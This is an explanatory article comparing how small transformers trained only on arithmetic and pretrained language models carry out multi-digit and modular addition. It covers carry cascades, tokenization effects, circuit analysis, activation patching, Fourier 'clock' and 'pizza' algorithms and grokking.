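# Arithmetic in toy transformers and in pretrained language models: how the mechanisms compare

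## The two kinds of model and the addition problem they face

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, can learn to add whole numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how they do it by relating a network's internal mechanisms to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists addition in small networks among the studies that brought the field from images to language. Addition suits this research because anyone can compute the right answer and say beforehand which sums are hard.

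Some researchers train small networks only on sums and then examine how they compute the answers. Others study large language models that picked up arithmetic while learning to predict text. The small networks seem to run compact, nearly exact procedures, while the large ones seem to combine many partial mechanisms. Whether findings about small networks apply to large ones depends on how the two differ, and they differ in more than size.

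### Size and training

A toy transformer is a small transformer that starts from random weights and learns only from arithmetic problems. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 of them for *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, mostly with two or three layers and about 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The vocabulary has 14 symbols, including the digits and a few signs. A program generates new sums at every training step. Five-digit addition alone has 10 billion possible questions, and a training run covers at most 4 million examples, so a network cannot do well by memorising answers.

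A pretrained model learns arithmetic as part of its training on general text. In *Modular Arithmetic* (the title refers to modules inside the network), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) studied four such models: Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, OLMo 2 with 7 billion and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. None had extra training in arithmetic, but each correctly answered at least 98.5% of a set of three-digit additions without carries.

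Toy and pretrained models usually differ in both size and training data, but the two can be varied separately. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of 300 million parameters, about thirty times the usual toy size, only on addition, and trained others of the same size on web text. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer to large language models.

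### Inside a transformer

A language model reads and writes tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, a single digit or an entire number. The model turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, a head at the equals sign can copy information from the residual stream at the tens digits. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Each of the many MLP neurons responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to it in proportion to the response. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a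 probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Toy transformers and pretrained models both learn by next-token prediction. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually comes next in a sequence more probable. To answer a sum, the model produces one token, appends it to the input and runs again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the model has to work out everything a token depends on within the pass that produces it.

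### Why the first digit is the hard one

Pupils learn to add column by column, starting from the right. When a column totals 10 or more, they carry a 1 to the column on its left. In 555+448, the units give 5+8=13, so they write 3 and carry 1. The tens give 5+4=9, and the carry makes 10, so they write 0 and carry 1 again. The hundreds also total 10 with the carry, so the answer is 1003.

Changing the 8 in 555+448 to a 4 gives 555+444, where every column sums to 9, nothing carries, and the answer is 999 instead of 1003. This change to the units column changes every digit of the answer, if 999 is written with four digits as 0999.

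Columns whose digits sum to 9 cause this. A column that sums to 8 or less never produces a carry, even if it receives one, and a column that sums to 10 or more always produces one. A column that sums to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one from the right. A cascading carry is one that passes through one or more columns that sum to 9.

For someone working from the right, a cascade is no harder than any other carry. But ordinary text puts the highest digit first, so the model must write the 1 of 1003 or the first 9 of 999 before it has written anything about the units column, which determines which answer is correct. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) observed that the highest digit depends on all the digits of both numbers. When they reversed the digits of the answers in the training data, a model with 10.6 million parameters needed far fewer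 examples.

Training also gives little direct help with the carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) point out in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that the training signal at the first answer digit rewards only that digit. The model has to acquire the information about lower columns as a by-product.

Long cascades are also rare. With random digits, the units column produces a carry 45% of the time, and each higher column sums to 9 10% of the time. A carry that starts in the units and runs through both the tens and the hundreds therefore occurs in about one in 220 three-digit sums. A network can ignore such sums and still score over 99% on a random test. Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of their training examples to make rare cases more common, and the resulting toy transformers handle cascades with a procedure that leaves open whether a column summing to 9 will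 carry until a lower column determines it.

The lookahead problem applies in full to a model that answers at once. A model that writes out its working can avoid much of the problem, because it can deal with the columns in any order before it states the answer, but its output is longer. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, found that leading language models use excessive numbers of tokens for even basic calculations.

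### Numbers on a circle

Ignoring carries, the answer digit in each column is the remainder when the sum of that column's digits is divided by 10, so 5+8 gives 3. This is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number p, as hours wrap around at 24.

Modular addition can be represented as adding angles on a circle. If the whole numbers are placed around a circle with ten positions, 36 degrees apart, 7 lands at 252 degrees. The number 17 lands there too, after one full turn, so both have the coordinates (cos 252°, sin 252°), or about (−0.31, −0.95). To compute 7+5, one adds the angle for 5, 180 degrees, to 252 and gets 432. This is the same point as 72 degrees, the position of 2, which is the last digit of 12.

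A Fourier feature of period T is a direction or plane in a model's activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer) along which the activations vary as a sine or cosine of the number, with period T. The circle above has period 10, so it clearly separates 7 from 8 but puts 7 and 17 at the same point. A circle of period 100 separates 7 from 17 by 36 degrees, but 7 from 8 by less than 4. Features with several periods together give both the number's last digit and its rough size. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined.

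### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A circuit is the subset of a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on a task. Researchers find one by looking for information inside the model and then interfering with the model to see what effect that information has.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's activations. For example, they might run a thousand sums through a model, record the residual stream at the equals sign, and train a probe to predict whether the units column carries. If the probe does well on new sums, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A failed probe proves even less, since another type of probe might succeed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls failure poor evidence that the information is absent. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of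 the method, repeats a warning that a complex probe may instead infer features the network never uses.

Probes also help researchers avoid overinterpreting a clear Fourier pattern. Number embeddings are mod-T separable if a linear probe can read a number's remainder on division by T from its embedding. Fu and colleagues proved that a Fourier feature of period T is necessary for this, but even a strong one is not sufficient. For T = 10, the average positions of numbers ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on can be well spread out while the individual numbers scatter so widely that the groups overlap.

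Ablation switches off a component, by setting its output to zero or replacing it with an average, to see how accuracy changes. If accuracy collapses, the model was relying on that component, though perhaps only for something general, such as recognising that the prompt is a sum. A component may still matter if accuracy holds, because other components can compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its function, about 70% in one measurement.

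Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs one prompt, saves an activation, and copies it into the run of another prompt. With the pair above, the researcher could save the output of one attention head during 555+448 and insert it at the same place during 555+444. If the first answer digit changes from the 9 of 999 to the 1 of 1003, that output is enough to produce the carry. Patching a component that only encodes that the prompt is an addition problem will have no effect, because both prompts are addition problems.

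Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether a component is sufficient, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If two heads each deliver the same carry, copying either one restores it, and disrupting either one alone has no effect. If the model needs both heads, copying one alone does not restore the carry, and disrupting either one removes it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the common habit of presenting a sufficient set of components as the mechanism when other routes may work equally well.

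Copying activations from one prompt to another can transfer more information than the researcher intended. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this risk, along with the risk of producing hidden states the model would never reach by itself. For example, replacing 555+444 with 555+448 changes the carry, but it also changes the units digit and the length of the answer (from 999 to 1003). A careful experiment adds a control such as 555+449, which carries in the same way as 555+448 but has a different units digit. Even with this control, the result holds only for the kind of prompt tested.

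### One digit per token or one number per token

A digit token holds one digit, while a whole-number token holds an entire number, such as 448. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen split numbers into digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Some older tokenizers follow neither rule. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) gives the example of 132 splitting into 1 and 32 while 232 splits into 23 and 2.

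Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann argue that the way numbers are split into tokens changes the task, because it determines how much of the answer the model must produce in one forward pass. Their example is 347+231=578. A random guess has a one in a thousand chance of getting the whole answer right in either format, but training divides up the problem differently. With whole-number tokens, the model must produce all three digits of 578 in a single pass, and if it gets the token wrong, the training signal does not show which digit was wrong. With digit tokens, it produces 5, then 7, then 8, and each digit has its own correction.

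When a tokenizer gives each whole number up to 999 its own token, 1003 has to be split. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits it into 100 and 3, so a model deciding between the answers 999 and 1003 must first choose between the tokens 999 and 100. For longer numbers whose three-digit groups line up, Fu and colleagues show that each output token is the sum of the matching input groups plus any carry from the group to the right, modulo 1000. The model therefore has to carry between three-digit groups rather than between single digits.

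Toy and pretrained studies often differ in token format as well as in pretraining. Quirke and colleagues use digit tokens. Much of the work on pretrained models uses Llama 3, which has whole-number tokens. If their mechanisms differ, the cause could be the general text, the size or the tokens, and a raw comparison confounds all of these. Other combinations exist:

| | Digit tokens | Whole-number tokens |
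|---|---|---|
| Toy transformers | Networks for multi-digit addition | Networks that treat each number as one symbol, common in work on modular addition |
| Pretrained models | Gemma 2, Qwen 2, Mistral | Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia |

Few papers mention this problem. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning in language models and found 11 that mention how the models split numbers. Another 83 compare models across the two formats without mentioning the difference. Comparing models within one column of the table removes the difference in tokens but doesn't separate the effects of size and training text. Comparing Llama 3 with Gemma 2 doesn't isolate the effect of tokens either, since the two models differ in many other ways. Separating the causes requires training models that differ in one respect at a time.

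## Circuit analysis of small transformers trained on multi-digit addition

### A one-layer model that misses long carries

*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyses a transformer with one layer and three attention heads that adds two five-digit numbers. The model treats each digit as one token and writes a six-digit answer, highest digit first, with a leading zero where necessary. It was trained on 1.8 million sums and answers about 99% of new ones correctly.

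The researchers first listed what any correct method has to do in each column: find the last digit of the column's sum, and detect whether the column produces a carry by itself or sums to exactly 9. They then followed the training loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, for each answer digit separately. The digits improved largely independently of one another, and in the middle columns the loss fell faster on sums without carries than on sums with carries. This suggested that the model has separate processes for each digit and each sub-task.

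The attention patterns fit this description. Starting at the equals sign, each head attends to the two digits of one column and moves one column to the right with each new answer digit. The three heads are one column apart, so at each step the model has information about three neighbouring columns. To produce the thousands digit, one head handles the sum in the thousands column. Another classifies the hundreds column as carrying, summing to 9 or neither. The third detects whether the tens column carries.

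The MLP then combines the three results. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP has memorised the right digit for each, though they did not test this. Ablating the head that handles the column's own sum raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. Ablating everything the model computes before the equals sign had no effect on its answers, so all the useful computation happens from the equals sign onward.

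The three columns the model uses are enough for 45+55=100, where the carry from the units passes through one column that sums to 9. In 445+555=1000, both the tens and the hundreds sum to 9, so the thousands digit depends on a carry from the units, which is outside those three columns.

The error rate supports this explanation. When Quirke and colleagues later trained a one-layer model to reproduce the result, it got 12,621 sums in a million wrong, or 1.26%. In 1.35% of random five-digit sums, a carry passes through two or more columns that sum to 9, so these long cascades could account for nearly all of the model's errors.

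Quirke and colleagues describe the one-layer model slightly differently, as computing only column sums and simple carries. They give the example of 555+446, which it answers with 0901 instead of 1001. A model limited to these operations would give that answer, but it would miss every carry that passes through a single column and fail on about 17% of random five-digit sums. The three-column description fits the measured accuracy much better, although it predicts the answer 0001 for 555+446.

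### An algorithm with an "uncertain" state

Quirke and colleagues later trained models with two or more layers, most of which handle long cascades correctly. They derived an algorithm from the models' attention patterns, ablations and activations. In the description below, columns are numbered from the right, starting with 0 for the units, and aₙ and bₙ are the two digits in column n.

The digit sum ignores carries:

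SAₙ = (aₙ + bₙ) mod 10

The carry state STₙ has three possible values:

- 0 if aₙ + bₙ is 8 or less (no carry)
- 1 if aₙ + bₙ is 10 or more (a carry)
- U, for uncertain, if aₙ + bₙ is 9

In the units column, a sum of 9 counts as 0, because no carry can arrive from the right.

A rule called TriAdd combines the states of neighbouring columns:

TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise

Applying it repeatedly gives the resolved carry SVₙ, which is the carry that actually leaves column n:

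SV₀ = ST₀
SV₁ = TriAdd(ST₁, ST₀)
SV₂ = TriAdd(TriAdd(ST₂, ST₁), ST₀)

Each answer digit is then (SAₙ + SVₙ₋₁) mod 10, and the extra digit at the front is the carry out of the highest column. For 555+448, the values are:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits to add | | 5+4 | 5+4 | 5+8 |
| SA, the digit sum | | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| ST, the carry state | | U | U | 1 |
| SV, the carry leaving the column | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
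| Carry arriving from the right | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Answer digit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If the 8 is changed to a 4, ST₀ becomes 0. Every SV is then 0 as well, and the answer is 0999.

TriAdd returns the first value that is not U, reading from the left, so the grouping of the columns doesn't matter and a model can start combining them before it reaches the units. As it reads the second number, 448, the combined state is U after the first 4, still U after the second 4, and 1 after the 8. However long the number is, the model only has to track one value with three possible states. Quirke and colleagues also wrote the algorithm as a Python program and ran a million additions without an error.

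A second layer seems to be necessary. Quirke and colleagues tried one-layer models with four or five heads, and also tried adding tokens between the question and the answer, but neither change reduced the loss. The smallest model that reduced it substantially had two layers with three heads each. One likely reason is that heads in the first layer can only read token embeddings, whereas heads in the second can read results the first layer computed at other positions.

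### Evidence that the models use the algorithm

Of the 46 models, 16 only add, 7 only subtract and 23 do both. Quirke and colleagues tested each on a million questions, and 29 models, including 27 that can add, made fewer than 10 errors.

The researchers searched each of these 27 models automatically for nodes that carry out the algorithm's steps. A node is an attention head or an MLP at one token position. To qualify as computing a carry state, for example, a node had to attend to the right pair of digits, and its outputs had to fall into three clusters, one each for 0, 1 and U. It also had to come after any nodes whose results it needed, and ablating it had to have the expected effect. They found nodes for every step in all 27 models.

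A search like this could succeed partly by luck, since the models have many nodes. A stronger test is to keep only the nodes in the proposed circuit. In one five-digit model, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 nodes and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, while random sets of 48 nodes retained none. When they used outputs from other sums instead of averages, which is a harsher ablation, the circuit retained 62% of the model's accuracy.

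The selected nodes account for most of the model's accuracy, but 94% still means an error in about one sum in 17, whereas the complete model made none in a million. The circuit therefore leaves out something the model needs for its near-perfect accuracy. The researchers ran this test on only one model of each type.

Researchers used activation patching to study the resolved carry in four models. When they copied in activations from a sum that differed only in the carry that decided a cascade, the affected answer digit changed and no others did. Copying activations from sums with the same carry did not change it. When they moved the carry signal gradually from "no carry" to "carry", the output switched abruptly, as it should if the model treats the carry as a yes-or-no value. This happened in addition models for 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 digits.

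Several heads usually deliver the same carry, so ablating one of them has little effect. Because of this redundancy, the search also missed important heads. In a six-digit model that both adds and subtracts, the selected nodes retained only about half of the accuracy on subtractions with positive answers, and 37% on those with negative answers. Restoring about ten heads that the search had missed raised both to at least 94%.

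Beyond the shared steps, the models differ considerably. Different models may use different heads for the same step, or two heads together. Some models also compute a simple yes-or-no carry that the algorithm doesn't need. Redundancy grows with the number of digits, but it can shrink with training. One five-digit model used attention heads at 30 places after 15,000 training steps, while another with the same random seed used 22 after 40,000.

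The algorithm describes what the models compute better than where and when they compute it. As written, it resolves every carry by the equals sign, but the researchers' probes detected the resolved carry only later, at the positions where the model produces the answer digits. The delay was two tokens in five- and six-digit models and three in eight-digit models. In their detailed map of a five-digit model, a first-layer head computes a carry across several columns from other first-layer results, which a head in the same layer cannot read. Either the head must work directly from the digits, or the second layer must do some of the combining.

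Quirke and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They have not shown that any single head selects the column that decides a cascade, and they could not reliably locate the source of the carry in the models for longer numbers.

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, independently found a similar division of labour. He trained small models on three-digit additions with results below 1000. Most were encoder-only, so every position could attend to every other and the model output all the answer digits at once. In his two-layer models, the first layer adds the digits and separates sums below 10 from larger ones, with 9 as a special case. An attention head in the second layer helps determine which columns receive a carry, and the final MLP adds the carry.

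With that MLP ablated, the model still got over 90% of the digits right in sums without carries. Accuracy on digits that needed a carry fell to between 0 and 14%. Adding the missing 1 by hand corrected nearly all the errors, so the model had evidently computed everything except that final addition. The experiment supports the separate treatment of 9, but it cannot show how a model resolves a longer cascade, because all the results are below 1000 and a carry can pass through only the tens column.

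Kruthoff also reports "suggestive evidence" of the same procedure in three fine-tuned language models with 7 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their findings extend to large models, which they note seem to add using different, hybrid circuits.

### How much the training set-up contributed

Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of the training data to include rare cases more often, which made it easier for their models to learn a clean algorithm. For addition, they changed random digits of one number so that those columns summed to 9. Without this change, the longest carry cascades in ten-digit addition would occur in only about three of every 10,000 sums.

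It's hard to tell how much the extra cascades mattered. They credit the extra cascades with lowering the loss, but also list them among the changes that sped up training without reducing the loss. The two statements may refer to models of different sizes. Quirke and Barez's one-layer model was also trained on extra cascades and still failed on them, so the data alone were not enough. Kruthoff doesn't mention adding cascades, and his two-layer models reached perfect accuracy, but on sums with much shorter cascades. A direct test would train the same two-layer model on long numbers with and without the extra examples.

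Training on new sums at every step also favoured a general method. So did giving each digit its own token, because the model then did not have to work out which digits a number contains.

Quirke and Barez found that their one-layer model worked with two, three or four attention heads, and they chose three because the attention patterns were clearest. Each head seemed to do several jobs in the two-head version, while two heads seemed to share one job in the four-head version. The neat assignment of one task to each head is therefore partly a result of choosing the version that was easiest to interpret.

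Number format can matter even more in multiplication, where carries are larger. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. They adjusted the training data so that problems with many carries were common. Their best model answered 89% of the problems correctly with a space between digits, but accuracy was 1% without spaces.

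In the successful models, the activations at the space before each answer digit lie on a ring, and their position on it corresponds to the size of the carry. For one of the middle digits, copying this activation from another problem made the model output the digit implied by that problem's carry in up to 84% of cases. In nearly every pair, the two problems had matching column sums, so the result doesn't show whether the activation encodes the carry or the column's total including the carry.

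Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because they give the model a separate position to compute each digit. Without spaces, the same position has to represent one digit and predict the next. They have not tested this explanation, and the 1% figure comes from a single training run. They also suggest that pretrained models lack an explicit carry because their training never used such a format, but they did not train a model on general text to test this. However, extra tokens made no difference to the one-layer addition model of Quirke and colleagues.

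### Learning the highest digit first

Transformers can learn the digits of a sum in the opposite order to the one in which pupils work them out. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a 10.6-million-parameter model to add four numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 999. It learned to predict the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. The order was the same when the model had to write the answer in reverse, units first, which lets it calculate from right to left.

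Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how informative each digit of the question is about the answer. A high first digit in one number makes a large total more likely, so the model can improve its guess from that digit alone. But one number's units digit gives no information about the total's units digit, because the other numbers' units digits could be anything.

Knowing whether a column carries narrows the possible values of its answer digit. For example, if one of the two numbers being added has a units digit of 7 and the units column doesn't carry, the units digit of the answer must be 7, 8 or 9. A model that has learned something about the higher digits, and so about the carries into them, can therefore start to learn the lower ones.

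To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The model then failed to learn any of the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The random digits might themselves have disrupted training, so in another experiment the researchers kept the correct answers but removed the training signal for the thousands digit. Accuracy on the lower digits again stayed close to chance. Larger models, with 20 million and 100 million parameters, also learned the digits from highest to lowest on this task. So did Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model pretrained on general text, when the researchers fine-tuned it.

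The results of Quirke and Barez agree only partly with those of Zhao and colleagues. Their one-layer model also learned the first answer digit quickly, and its loss after training was less than 0.001 at that digit and 0.046 at the tens digit. But it learned the units digit quickly too, which may be because adding two digits is simpler than adding four. The training data may also matter, since Zhao and colleagues' explanation assumes numbers drawn uniformly, while Quirke and Barez added extra cascades, which change the relationships between digits.

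Whether reversing the answers helps also depends on the task. Reversal helped the small model of Lee and colleagues, but the model in the four-number experiment learned faster with answers in the normal order.

The order of learning doesn't determine the model's final algorithm, and Zhao and colleagues did not examine circuits. A model could start with a rough estimate of the total and later develop an exact procedure. Quirke and colleagues found possible evidence of this kind of change in one of their models. When that model needs the carry from the tens for a later answer digit, it recalculates a simple version from the digits. It uses the more accurate value from earlier in the sequence only when the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the model learned the simple version first, which was enough for about 90% accuracy, and added the correction later.

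### Failure on longer sums

Quirke and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of digits. The procedure they describe works for numbers of any length, but a model trained on five-digit sums won't necessarily be able to add six-digit numbers. Kruthoff's three-digit models learned to add six-digit numbers only after he included a few longer sums in training or fine-tuned the models. He points out that "algorithm" is, strictly speaking, too strong a word for what the models learned.

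*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) studies how very small models fail on arithmetic problems unlike their training data, or "out of distribution" (OOD). The models were trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums contain every combination of two digits and an incoming carry, so the models had seen every rule needed to add longer numbers column by column.

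A one-layer model answered 92% of two-digit sums correctly. When Shintani wrote the same sums with extra zeros, so that 49+07 became 049+007, accuracy fell to 0.08%. The model's calculation depended on particular positions in the text. Other ways of representing position barely helped, but adding such sums to the training data raised accuracy on them to 44%.

Even with this problem reduced, the models could not add true three-digit numbers. In two-digit sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1 and only shows whether the tens carried. The models still treated it this way even when the correct digit was, for example, 5. Adding training examples that targeted this mistake made the models favor the correct digit, while adding the same amount of ordinary data did not. After the targeted training, the top two digits were right in 31 to 69% of answers, depending on the type of sum,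 up from 4% or less. But at most 4.5% of complete answers were correct, because the lower digits were usually wrong.

Training on examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones next raised accuracy to between 54 and 70%, compared with 31 to 42% for models given ordinary data instead. In a larger two-layer model, when the upper digits were correct, nearly all the remaining errors were in the tens digit alone. Additional training on those cases raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66 to 82%.

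Shintani's models are much smaller than those of Quirke and colleagues and were less reliable even on the sums they had trained on. Shintani did not identify their circuits, so larger models might fail for other reasons. But his results show that a model can train on examples of every column rule and still not learn to apply the rules in a new column. Quirke and colleagues demonstrated exact addition for the length and format on which each of their models trained.

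### Calculating with values instead of digits

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) propose in *Arithmetic with Language Models* that a small transformer can add using the numbers' values instead of working through the columns. They suggest that the model first converts each number's digits into a representation of its value, then estimates the total much as a statistical regression would, and converts the result back into digits.

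Their main model has 701,000 parameters and adds binary numbers from 0 to 127. It writes the lowest digit first, so the lookahead problem does not arise. After training on three quarters of the 16,384 possible sums, it answered the remaining quarter almost perfectly.

Maltoni and Ferrara then changed which sums they withheld from training. When they withheld 4,096 sums whose written digits were similar, the model still answered all of them correctly. When they withheld the 4,096 sums in which both numbers were between 32 and 95, the model answered 93.7% of them correctly, and a second model, based on the small open-source program nanoGPT, answered 82%. The researchers take these results as evidence for their account, because regression works less well in a range of values without training examples.

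A model that works on digits could also produce this result if it processes neighbouring columns together, as the one-layer model of Quirke and Barez does. In seven-digit binary, the numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those that begin with 01 or 10, so withholding these sums removes every example that pairs two such beginnings. The model might then have trouble with the missing combinations. Withholding the sums chosen for similar digits leaves no such gap.

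Maltoni and Ferrara also found that inputs with similar values had similar activations in the middle of the network, while near the beginning and end similarity depended more on the written digits. But they compared activations only for sums of a number with itself. In binary, every column of such a sum is either 0+0, which never carries, or 1+1, which always does. None of these sums contains a cascading carry, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the model handles one.

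In their most direct test, they trained a linear probe to predict the total from the middle layer and removed the information it used. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0.13%, while removing the same amount of information at random had no effect, so the model clearly depends on what they removed. However, a binary number's value is a weighted sum of its digits, so a linear probe could also recover the total from activations that store each answer digit separately, and removing that information would damage the digits too. To tell whether the model stores the total itself or only the separate digits, an experiment would have to change one column's carry inside the model and check whether only the digits that depend on it change. Quirke and colleagues did this for their decimal models, which write the highest digit first, but nobody has reported it for the binary ones.

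## Circuit analysis of small transformers that treat each number as one symbol

Multi-digit networks receive numbers split into digits. If each number has its own token instead, the network starts with no information about how the numbers relate. The tokens for 47 and 48 are as unrelated as those for any two words, so the network has to learn the numbers' order and spacing from examples.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. It reads two numbers and an equals sign, each as a single token, and outputs the answer as a single token. For example, 70+50 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. The numbers aren't split into digits, so the network doesn't have to carry between columns. It has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it learned from 30%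 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

### Adding by rotation

The network places the numbers on several circles. Each circle has a frequency k, and counting through all 113 numbers takes k full turns around it. Adding 1 to a number rotates its position by the angle w = 2πk/113, so the number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa).

To find the position of a+b, the network uses two standard identities:

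cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

The ten-position circle for addition modulo 10 makes a small example, with k = 1. On it, 7 has the coordinates (−0.31, −0.95) and 6 has (−0.81, −0.59). The identities give:

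cos: (−0.31)(−0.81) − (−0.95)(−0.59) = 0.25 − 0.56 = −0.31

sin: (−0.95)(−0.81) + (−0.31)(−0.59) = 0.77 + 0.18 = 0.95

The point (−0.31, 0.95) is at 108 degrees, the position of 3, which is the last digit of 13. The answer 3 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 get 0.81, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, gets −1.

With 113 numbers on a circle, the neighbours are much closer together. Whatever the frequency, the two nearest wrong answers score 0.998, so one circle barely separates them from the right one. But circles with different frequencies have different neighbours. The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and adds up the scores. For 70+50, the formula gives these scores for the right answer and three wrong ones:

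| Frequency | 7 (correct) | 8 | 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total, with equal weights | 5 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

A wave of frequency 14 repeats about every eight numbers (113/14 = 8.07), so it hardly distinguishes 7 from 15 or 23. Frequency 35 rules out 15, and frequency 52 counts against 23. The answer 8 is only one away from the right answer, 7, but has the lowest total in the table, so the algorithm does not start with a rough estimate and refine it.

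### Evidence for the algorithm

In the trained weights, only six of the 56 possible frequencies are prominent in the number embeddings, and the later parts of the network use five of them.

Attention does some of the multiplying, because a head's output is the information it copies multiplied by its attention weight. In two of the heads, the information and the weight both vary as waves of the same frequency, so multiplying them produces the products in the identities. The other two heads mainly amplify the embeddings. Most MLP neurons also work at a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues looked in the MLP's activations for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at each of the five frequencies, the predicted wave explained 93 to 98% of the variation.

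They then tested whether the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the answer scores greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the signal was only noise. This evidence is stronger than Quirke and colleagues' evidence for their five-digit addition circuit, where ablating everything else reduced the model's accuracy by 6%.

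Four more networks that started from different random weights used the same algorithm, but each had its own set of three or four frequencies.

### Grokking

The network learned this algorithm long after it had memorised its training examples. It had memorised them by about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set), but its accuracy on new questions was still poor and rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. This sudden late generalisation is known as grokking.

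Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside the network was more gradual. They measured how well the network performed with only its five final frequencies, and how well it performed on the training examples without them. Both measures began to change thousands of epochs before accuracy on new questions jumped. The periodic circuit was forming while the memorised answers were still in place. The network lost those answers between about 9,400 and 14,000 epochs, and accuracy on new questions rose. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes these memorised answers as noise that holds back the general algorithm.

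Nanda and colleagues attribute the loss of the memorised answers to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The periodic circuit can solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok.

Grokking also requires limited training data. Networks trained on at least 60% of the possible questions generalised immediately and still learned the periodic algorithm. A one-layer transformer that received new five-digit sums at every step did not grok either, but one that saw only 700 sums did. A pretrained model could therefore learn a periodic algorithm without a sudden jump in accuracy.

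### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the clock because it adds angles as a clock adds hours. They found that small changes to a network can produce a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention so that the network always gave both numbers the same weight. Such a network can average the two embeddings but cannot use attention to multiply them. The average of two points on a circle is a point inside it:

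½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) sin(w(a+b)/2)

For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite pizza slices. The direction of the line gives half the angle of the sum. To double it, the network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which needs only absolute values. These are easy for its MLP neurons, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. The resulting score is the clock's score with an additional factor:

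|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

The additional factor causes errors when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. With only one circle left in its embeddings, the fixed-attention network got 33% of sums right, and with three it got 91%. A standard network needed only three circles to get 100% right.

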